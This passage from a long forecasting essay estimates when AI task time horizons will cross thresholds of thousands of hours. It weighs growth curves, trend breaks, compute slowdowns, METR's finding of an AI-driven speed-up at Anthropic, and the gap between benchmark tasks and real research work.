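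The revision also shows how far a forecast can move without new measurements. With Lifland's central values, the new model dated the superhuman coder about five years later than the old model's superexponential case did. The boost from AI-assisted research was smaller, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored diminishing returns, and this added about two years. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. Updated parameter values, mostly for horizon growth, added the remaining year. Forecasters who use such a model should therefore vary its structure as well as its inputs.

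### Weighting the curves

The exponential should get the largest single weight because it needs the fewest assumptions and has described the data reasonably well. An upward bend should also get substantial weight, given the infinite-horizon argument and the power-law fit. Slower growth, including a ceiling, should get some weight because the saturating curve fitted the data as well as the others did.

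The table gives the probability of crossing each threshold by the end of 2028, starting from a horizon of exactly 40 hours. The weights are illustrative, and the next doubling time follows the distribution from the previous section, which has a median of 119 days.

| Curve | Weight | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 30% | 89% | 67% |
| Exponential | 45% | 68% | 25% |
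| Each doubling 10% longer | 15% | 38% | 3% |
| Ceiling below 2,000 hours | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 63% | 32% |

Moving the 30% weight on the shrinking-doublings curve to the exponential lowers the average probability only from 63% to 57% for a 2,000-hour threshold, but from 32% to 19% for a 10,000-hour one. Forecasters can mostly ignore the curve's shape if their threshold is a few hundred hours, but not if it is several years.

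Forecasters can easily double count here. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of an upward bend or a single step up to a faster exponential. Because both are possible, this growth supports each explanation less than it would if the other were ruled out. A forecaster who expects a chip shortage to slow growth should include that slowdown either in the curve or as a separate break in the trend, but not both.

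Future horizon measurements will shift these weights slowly. Starting from 40 hours, the exponential reaches about 400 hours after a year and the 10% curve about 580, a difference of half a doubling. The error in a single measured horizon is about 1.1 doublings, and the curves differ by twice that only after about 20 months. By then the faster curve is at about 8,300 hours and two weeks from crossing the 10,000-hour threshold. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, but a forecaster who waits to see clearly which curve is right may find out only as the horizon crosses the threshold.

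The doubling times reported so far weakly support the exponential. If the curve were bending strongly upward, the November 2026 doubling time should be shorter than January's. It is longer, although the two come from different task suites.

Testing one model on tasks of very different lengths could give an answer sooner. If long tasks differ less in difficulty than short ones, a model's success rate should fall less between 100-hour and 400-hour tasks than between 10-hour and 40-hour tasks. METR's longer suite may allow that comparison if its estimates of how long the tasks take humans are accurate enough.

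In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost more to build and to time. If that happened, nobody could tell whether horizons were growing at a steady exponential rate or heading towards infinity. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if researchers had measured that well every six months for the past few years.

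## Allowing for a break in the trend

The curves so far bend gradually, but a trend break would change the pace of progress within a few months. A chip shortage could slow progress, a new training method could speed it up, and AI companies could decide to hold back.

### The arithmetic of a break

Suppose the horizon needs n more doublings, and the doubling time changes from D₁ to D₂ after s months. By then the horizon has doubled s/D₁ times, and each remaining doubling takes D₂ months:

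time to threshold = s + (n − s/D₁) × D₂

The horizon has to double 5.64 times to go from 40 to 2,000 hours, which takes 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the doubling time lengthens to seven months after the first year, the horizon will have doubled 3.33 times by then, and the other 2.31 doublings will take 16 months, so it will reach 2,000 hours after 28 months. The table gives the date it reaches 2,000 hours for breaks at other times, counting from 20 November 2026.

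| When the pace changes | Doubling time lengthens to 7 months | Doubling time shortens to 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| At once | March 2030 | September 2027 |
| After 6 months | September 2029 | December 2027 |
| After 12 months | March 2029 | March 2028 |
| After 18 months | October 2028 | June 2028 |
| Never | July 2028 | July 2028 |

Slowing down moves the date further than speeding up. An immediate slowdown to seven months delays the crossing by 19 months, while halving the doubling time at once brings it forward by only ten. The delay from a slowdown is

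delay = (n − s/D₁) × (D₂ − D₁)

so it is largest for an early break and a distant threshold. A break that comes after the crossing makes no difference.

A one-off jump in ability matters much less than a lasting change of pace. If a company trains an unusually large model and the horizon gains one extra doubling, the crossing comes one doubling time earlier, which is 3.6 months here. If the pace doubles permanently, the crossing comes ten months earlier. The first few measurements after either event can look the same.

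### If computing power grows more slowly

The horizon has grown while AI companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they use. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how one depends on the other. In their model the horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the efficiency of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

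Algorithms improve because companies run experiments, which use an amount E of computing power:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute grow together, it follows that

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

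where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra training compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant as well. Halving the growth rate of compute would then double the doubling time of the horizon.

They checked whether γ is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The largest models fell slightly below the line, which may be a sign of diminishing returns.

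Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than a plain extrapolation suggests. The delay is longest for high thresholds because more of their doublings come after the slowdown. When the researchers also allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

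Those dates are already outdated. If the press reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, the frontier reached a one-week horizon in November 2026, earlier than even the extrapolation without a slowdown implied. The proportional rule may still hold, but its effect is smaller when the horizon grows quickly, because the trend crosses more thresholds before compute slows. If the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028 and the doubling time goes from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the horizon will already have passed 167 hours by then. It will reach 2,000 hours in February 2029, seven months later than without the slowdown, and 10,000 hours in July 2030, fifteen months later.

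The rule also assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiments alone, so having more or better researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more, since their numbers and skill can grow far faster than a company's staff.

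### Deriving a break from its causes

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that includes AI labour and reduces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to eight. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original horizon study, built it in about 15 hours. The model does not use the time horizon, because Kwa thinks the horizon is too poorly defined to show whether growth is superexponential. The note appears in METR's *Notes*, a series METR labels rough and speculative.

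The model has two equations. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency S improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can automate. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β again measures how much harder improvements become to find. The second equation makes automation depend on effective compute:

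f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, v sets how quickly automation increases as models improve, and σ is the same S-shaped function METR uses for its success curves. The two equations form a loop because better software raises f, which frees human labour to improve the software.

Kwa assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then about twice a year from 2030, and more slowly after that. The changes around 2029 produce a break in progress, and its size follows from the equations. Once software growth has settled, its rate is

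growth rate of S = [α × (growth rate of L + growth rate of 1/(1 − f)) + ζ × growth rate of C] / β

At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is 0.21, ζ is 0.69 and β is 0.65. Before the change, with AI automating half of research tasks, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Afterwards it grows about fivefold a year, even if AI automates nearly all research tasks. Effective compute therefore doubles about 30% fewer times a year. If the horizon rises with effective compute as Whitfill and colleagues suppose, a horizon doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 5.1 months.

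A slowdown of that size in 2029 hardly matters on the fast trend. Even if all of it came on 1 January, the horizon would reach 10,000 hours only about six weeks late, in May 2029. On a trend that doubles every seven months, the same sudden slowdown would delay the 2,000-hour crossing by about six months. In practice, software progress would take more than a year to fall halfway from its old pace to its new one, so the delays would be shorter.

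The median forecast from Kwa's model is that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by 2032. In a revised version of the note, METR (2026) lists two deliberately conservative assumptions: AI never automates every task, and the tasks it can do never substitute for those it can't. Kwa's parameters are educated guesses, and he could not test the model on earlier years because AI did little of the research before 2025. The model is best used to estimate how a change in staff or compute, which the forecaster must specify, would affect the pace of progress.

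### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence for a break towards faster progress comes from a single company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. According to passages quoted in the newsletter thezvi, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

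METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast, on well-specified tasks, as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though part of that rise appears only in unreleased models. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates the training of three of these models to between July and October 2026.

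METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, then without that help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the report, can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

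In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the rate of progress can double without faster growth in training compute only if experimental compute grows faster. With the value of λ/β they cite for OpenAI, about 0.95, the exponential growth rate of experimental compute would have to roughly triple. A company whose experimental compute had been growing fourfold a year would need it to grow almost seventyfold a year. Growth that fast is hard to believe, so if METR is right about the doubling, the proportional link between compute and progress has probably stopped holding at Anthropic.

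A doubling is also surprising in Kwa's model, where research output rises only slowly with labour. To double Anthropic's research output, AI would have to multiply its researchers' effective labour by 27 at the midpoint of his ranges, or by seven at the most favourable end. In informal polls on Slack, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Taken literally, that gain would multiply research output by 1.7 at the midpoint and by 2.4 at the most favourable end. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

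*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress overall only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similarly small speed-up in 2026, between 1.15 and 1.3, and after METR's report he said that he had been seriously wrong.

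### Other explanations for the speed-up

Toby Ord thinks the test scores are consistent with a smaller change. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that Anthropic's scores have been rising about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Benjamin Todd considered a similar explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* before METR's study. He notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. On Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ, five times the training compute adds about one doubling to the horizon. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months. A forecaster's starting horizon would also already include this gain, so extrapolating it as a faster pace would be a mistake.

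Todd's other possible explanations were that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, that AI was learning general skills that would make growth superexponential, and that AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. At the time, he did not think the last of these was happening. METR's report is evidence that it now is, but catching up may still explain part of the change. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, and METR accepts that the company's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

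METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version showed a speed-up of about two times, so the result is unlikely to be a statistical accident. These checks do less to answer Ord's objection, which concerns the cause of the rise. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

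Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR does not accept payment for such work and was free to publish its overall conclusions, so its judgement deserves considerable weight, though less than data that others could reanalyse.

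The more serious difficulty for forecasting the frontier is that a twofold speed-up at Anthropic has not shown up in the horizon trend, whose latest reported doubling time is no shorter than January's. Anthropic catching up to the frontier could explain the difference, and so could its unreleased models, which improve its internal record before they affect the public one. The forecaster therefore shouldn't just halve the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8. A speed-up between Ord's factor of 1.4 and METR's factor of 2 is plausible for Anthropic, and a smaller one is plausible for the frontier as a whole.

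METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. A forecaster can reasonably treat an involuntary slowdown as less likely in 2027 than in 2028 or 2029, when compute growth slows under both OpenAI's projection and Kwa's assumptions.

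### Slowing down by choice

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. He defines a wall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find neither a new architecture nor any other useful way to spend their resources. A deliberate slowdown is a different kind of break because the companies could still go faster.

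This became a practical question in 2026. On 12 September, while METR's staff were still working with Anthropic's data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for October, so the call had not visibly slowed Anthropic by then, though a few weeks is too short to judge.

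A forecaster has to decide whether the claim is that companies could build a system by a certain date or that they will. Carlsmith's premise concerns what companies could build, while the dated probability of an advanced-planning system concerns what they will build. The two are related by

P(exists by date) = P(could exist by date) × P(exists, given that it could)

If there is a 70% chance that companies will be able to build the system by the end of 2028, and a 90% chance that they will have built it by then if they are able to, the probability that it will exist by then is 63%. Using 70% as the forecast assumes that companies are certain to have built the system if they can.

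METR's trend does not correspond exactly to either claim. It records models that companies built and released under the competition and regulation of the time, so extending it gives what they will build if they keep behaving as they have. A forecaster has to add a deliberate slowdown as a break in the trend. A slowdown can also delay the date at which companies could build the system, because stopping research prevents the discoveries it would have produced. Stopping only the last training run or the public release does not change that date. Stopping only the release does not change the dated probability either, because a system that a company has trained but not released still exists.

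The effect on the date depends on who slows down. If every developer stops for six months, the crossing comes six months later. If only the leader stops and its closest rival is three months behind at the same pace, the rival takes over the frontier and the crossing comes just three months later. If every developer works at half the usual pace for a year, the delay is six months. In general, slowing from a doubling time of D₁ to D₂ for w months costs

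delay = w × (1 − D₁/D₂)

provided that the old pace returns afterwards and the crossing falls after the slowdown.

A voluntary pause of a few weeks or months moves the date less than changing the threshold by one doubling. A lasting agreement to go slower could move it by years. Rapid progress makes such an agreement more likely because it alarms people, so a forecaster should give a deliberate slowdown more weight in scenarios where the horizon grows quickly.

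### Putting a break into the forecast

A convenient way to spread a break over the coming years is a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a break happens if it has not happened yet. If h is the combined rate for breaks in both directions, the probability of no break within t years is

P(no break) = e^(−h × t)

Past trends give a rough estimate of h. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a past acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examines, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's horizon series covers nearly eight years and contains one clear acceleration and no lasting slowdown. A common way to estimate the rate of rare events is to add a half to the number observed and divide by the number of years, which avoids a rate of zero when none have occurred. For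 METR's series, this gives about 19% a year for a break towards faster progress and 6% for a break towards slower progress. The expected slowdown in compute and the calls for pacing justify raising the 6% to 10% or more.

The evidence on causes can supply the sizes of the breaks. A speedup might multiply the pace by 1.5, close to Ord's estimate and near the lower end of METR's range. A slowdown might halve the pace, as Whitfill and colleagues' rule implies if the growth rate of compute halves. The table applies these sizes to the exponential curve, using the same starting horizon and doubling-time distribution as the earlier comparison of curves. It allows at most one break before the end of 2028.

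| Yearly hazard | Crosses 2,000 hours by end of 2028 | Crosses 10,000 hours by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 68% | 25% |
| 20% faster, 10% slower | 68% | 31% |
| 10% faster, 20% slower | 59% | 24% |

In the middle row, there is a 53% chance of no break by the end of 2028, a 31% chance of a break to a faster trend and a 16% chance of a break to a slower one. For the 2,000-hour threshold, the two kinds of break offset each other almost exactly, so the probability of crossing stays at 68%. That probability is 88% if the trend speeds up and 29% if it slows down. Learning that a break has happened, and in which direction, should therefore change the forecast much more than allowing for one in advance.

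A forecaster who has given 30% to a curve with shrinking doubling times should apply the faster hazard only to the exponential curve, to avoid counting the effect of AI-assisted research twice. With the earlier curve weights, replacing the exponential row with the middle row of this table raises the probability of crossing 10,000 hours by the end of 2028 from 32% to about 35% and leaves the probability for 2,000 hours at 63%.

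The distribution for the doubling time can cause the same error. It already gives 15% to the long-run value of 196 days, which covers a return to the old pace of growth, so a slower hazard should cover only new causes, such as a fall in the growth of compute or an agreement between companies. Similarly, the doubling time of 3.6 months already includes whatever Anthropic's speed-up has contributed to released models, so a faster hazard should cover only future acceleration.

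A break in the trend would take time to show up in measured horizons. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 to 7 months, it would take 16 months for the frontier to fall short of the old trend by twice the error of a single measurement. Data from inside the companies could reveal a break sooner, as METR's data on three unreleased models at Anthropic did, but only if the companies let outsiders examine the data and publish what they find.

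## Correcting for the difference between test tasks and real work

Every crossing date so far is based on a time horizon on test tasks, usually 40 hours. OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work suggest a horizon of just over two hours on that work, at the same 50% success rate. A forecaster whose threshold refers to real projects has to correct for the gap between test tasks and real work, and the correction is much larger if the gap is growing.

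### What the test tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. As already noted, a program scores every task, and no other agents are involved. Few tasks require the agent to ration a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. By contrast, someone launching a product has a limited budget and competitors who respond, and a bad first release can lose customers permanently. Lee adds that in real workplaces, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

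In Ord's constant-failure model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the rate of fatal mistakes. That rate is e × f, where e is the number of mistakes an agent makes per hour of human working time and f is the share of them that ruin the task. Therefore

gap = (e_work × f_work) / (e_test × f_test)

If the agent makes mistakes equally often on test tasks and in real work, but a mistake in real work is five times as likely to be fatal, the gap is a factor of five. It stays the same as the agent improves, because the mistake rate is equal in both settings and cancels out of the ratio. The gap widens if the mistake rate falls faster on test tasks than in real work.

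There is some reason to expect AI models to do better on test tasks than on real work. AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can score, by rewarding the attempts that pass. METR therefore considers it hard to write scoreable tasks that do not overestimate performance on real work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

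### Messier tasks, stricter judges and other domains

Kwa and colleagues also scored every task that takes people at least a minute on 16 "messiness factors", meant to capture some of these differences. On the messier half of the tasks, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have treated this as its main result, since the messier tasks better represent what software engineers do.

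But 30% is a success rate, not a horizon, and it depends on the length of the messy tasks as well as their messiness. It also comes from models released by early 2025. Suppose a model succeeded on 30% of messy tasks at the length where it succeeded on 50% of all tasks. On METR's curve, its horizon for messy tasks would be 2.3 times shorter with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, or about four times shorter with Claude Opus 4.6's gentler slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap delays a crossing by four to seven months.

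Automatic scoring also misses defects that a person would notice. Agents do worse under holistic scoring, in which a reviewer judges whether the result is good enough to use. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

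A rejection rate like this does not convert into a single gap. Let q be the share of passing work that a reviewer accepts, and suppose it is the same for tasks of every length. Then

P(usable) = q / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If q is 50%, the chance of usable work is below 50% however short the task, so there is no 50% horizon. If q is 80%, the 50% horizon of an agent with the slope of Opus 4.6 shrinks by a factor of 2.3, and there is no 80% horizon. Strict review therefore matters most to a forecaster who requires high reliability. These results overstate the practical loss, because a rejected change may need only a quick repair, and maintainers presumably reject some changes written by people too.

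The gap is larger still where the work needs skills that the suite barely tests. Time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. That difference amounts to 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Both horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the gap looks constant. It matters much more for a system that has to work through a screen than for one that can act through code and text.

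### Witkin's other objections

More seriously, Witkin argues that METR's scale itself is unsound. METR recruited the people it timed on the tasks mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and the published horizons relied on 286 successful attempts, which Witkin estimates at about three per task. He considers this sample far too small and biased to represent software engineers in general. METR also paid these people by the hour, so they earned more if they took longer.

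The pay scheme also rewarded speed, with one bonus for succeeding and a larger one for being the fastest. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would get $200 for succeeding and another $400 for beating everyone else. Wasting an hour would earn $100 but put the $400 at risk. Some people may still have worked slowly, especially if they had no chance of being fastest. If they did, the human times and the horizons are both too long, but an error shared by all tasks does not change the doubling time.

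He also found that models might have seen many of the tasks in training. He identified 35 of the 46 task families from HCAST. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without solutions. METR later tested Opus 4.6 with the public tasks removed and found no sign of memorisation, which weakens this objection.

One of the original METR paper's main authors accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, and that different conventions for setting human times could change the horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. He acknowledges that METR could be biasing its selection of tasks by mostly writing ones that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. He also can't explain why OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance software job and a model's success on it, although the price should roughly track the hours of work.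 He still stands by the horizon's long-run growth rate.

Witkin is right that the hours on METR's scale are not hours of ordinary employment. To convert between them, a forecaster needs records of real work, because re-analysing METR's tasks can't give the conversion rate. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, since a biased scale can still show growth if the bias stays the same.

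### OpenAI's records of its own research

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed records so far. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

OpenAI had described its method in September. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks staff gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably overstates the agents' success rate, because tasks that are hard to judge are often also difficult to complete.

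Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI changed its method for November. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the new figures count tasks that agents completed without human intervention. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The September and November reports therefore do not form a single series, and a forecaster should measure growth within the November report.

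Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

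Because of this spread, the overall success rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If a fifth of all tasks shifted from writing code for running models to monitoring training runs, the rate would rise by 11 percentage points even if the models did not improve. That is about half the rise in the two-to-four-hour group. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from such changes. The rate could also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

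### Do the 50% and 80% horizons agree on growth?

METR's curve can turn the two groups into rough horizons. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, as the task lengths. They are one doubling apart, so the slope is

β = log2(odds of success on shorter tasks / odds of success on longer tasks)

In March the odds were 0.30 and 0.15, which gives a slope β of 1.0. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives 0.66. The curve had become flatter, so the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% one. Holding the slope at 0.83, the average of the two, makes both horizons grow at the same pace.

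| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80%, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the time horizon on real work falls behind the benchmark horizon, slowly at 50% success and very quickly at 80%. With a shared slope, it doubles at almost exactly the benchmark's reported rate, once every 3.6 months. METR's own tests favoured a shared slope for its benchmark, but nobody has published such a test on OpenAI's tasks.

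The 80% figures are especially sensitive to small changes in the success rates because neither group of tasks had a rate near 80%. Raising one October rate by two percentage points and lowering the other by two moves the 80% horizon to 34 minutes or to under four minutes, depending on which one goes up. With the same changes, the 50% horizon stays between 1.6 and 2.6 hours. Success rates for shorter tasks, which OpenAI also tracks, would give a much more precise estimate of the 80% horizon.

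### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, bases his case on the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success. He finds that this length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. The benchmark-based estimates he derives from a general capability index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold. Google's chart covers only one period, so the claim that the gap is growing depends on OpenAI's data.

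Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. If 10% of OpenAI's October tasks were impossible, dividing the success rates by 0.9 would raise the 80% horizon in the separate-slopes fit from 16 minutes to 26, a factor of 1.6. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment does not change his conclusions, and 1.6 is small compared with 33.

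A larger share of the gap may come from a difference in units. METR measures tasks by how many hours they would take a skilled outsider, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced staff, a one-hour task in its records could be a ten-hour task on METR's scale, which would leave a gap of only a factor of 3.3. A forecaster should correct for this difference if their threshold is a month of work by an experienced employee, but not if it is a month of work by an outsider.

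Naam also argues that the gap is growing rapidly, and Faisal relays his estimate that it has roughly tripled since June. A steady trend at the reported benchmark pace can't explain that. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold in the four months to October, so the gap could triple only if the horizon on real work had shrunk. Naam says that horizon grew, but much more slowly than forecast. The benchmark-based estimate must therefore have more than tripled, which means it doubled at least every two and a half months. A jump in the capability index when a new model came out could have caused that, but the growth would not continue at the same rate.

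So there is a strong case that the gap is large, but only a weak one that it is widening rapidly. Agents can still be useful despite a large gap. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that often fails can still help people a great deal if they can check its work and try again.

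### Work that calls for judgement

OpenAI's records still leave out most of what a long plan requires, because a researcher has already decided what is worth doing before an agent gets the task. In its November update, METR tested a small part of what is missing by having models design new AI evaluations that it could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

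METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is an improvement, but these ratings are too few to estimate a growth rate. Even a count of zero useful designs is weak evidence about the true rate. If the staff had scored 20 designs and found none useful, that would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 14%. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

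Interviews at OpenAI gave similar results. Infobae reports that researchers who train the company's base models credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

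All of this belongs in the probability that no threshold on test tasks is sufficient, which the earlier example set at 20%. It can't be expressed as a multiple of the time horizon, because an agent that chooses the wrong project does not succeed by working on it for longer. Raising the 20% to 30% would cut every dated probability by an eighth. The quick improvement on evaluation design is a reason not to go much higher.

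### Turning the gap into a correction

A fixed gap between test tasks and real work delays the crossing date as much as dividing the current horizon by the same factor would. A 33-fold gap therefore adds 5.0 doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months each. This moves the crossing date for a one-year task at 80% reliability from April 2029 to October 2030. The next table applies several gaps to a threshold of 2,000 hours at 50% reliability, which the trend reaches in July 2028 without a correction.

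| Gap | Where it comes from | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Crossing date at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Naam's gap after a tenfold difference in units | 1.7 | 6 months | 12 months | February 2029 |
| 18 | 40 hours against 2.2 on OpenAI's tasks, at 50% | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months | October 2029 |
| 33 | Naam's gap for OpenAI, at 80% | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months | February 2030 |
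| 100 | Upper figure for visual computer use | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months | July 2030 |

If the gap is widening, the forecaster should instead apply the crossing-date formula to real work, using today's horizon and doubling time for that work. From 2.2 hours, a threshold of 2,000 hours is 9.8 doublings away. At 5.0 months per doubling, the 50% pace with separate slopes, the crossing comes in December 2030, 14 months later than with a fixed gap of 18. The gap would be growing about 1.9-fold a year. The 80% reading gives a much later date, because agents starting from 16 minutes and doubling every 19 months would take about 20 years to reach 2,000 hours. A two-point change in two success rates could erase that delay, so a forecaster should not put much weight on it.

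For a threshold in hours of real work, a fixed gap could reasonably be a factor of 3.3 to 33. Treating that as an 80% range gives a median of about ten, or 3.4 extra doublings, with a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings. It would be sensible to give perhaps a quarter of the weight to a gap that is still widening, with a doubling time of about five months on real work. With the exponential curve and the earlier distribution of doubling times, the fixed gap alone lowers the probability of crossing 2,000 hours by the end of 2028 from 68% to about one in six.

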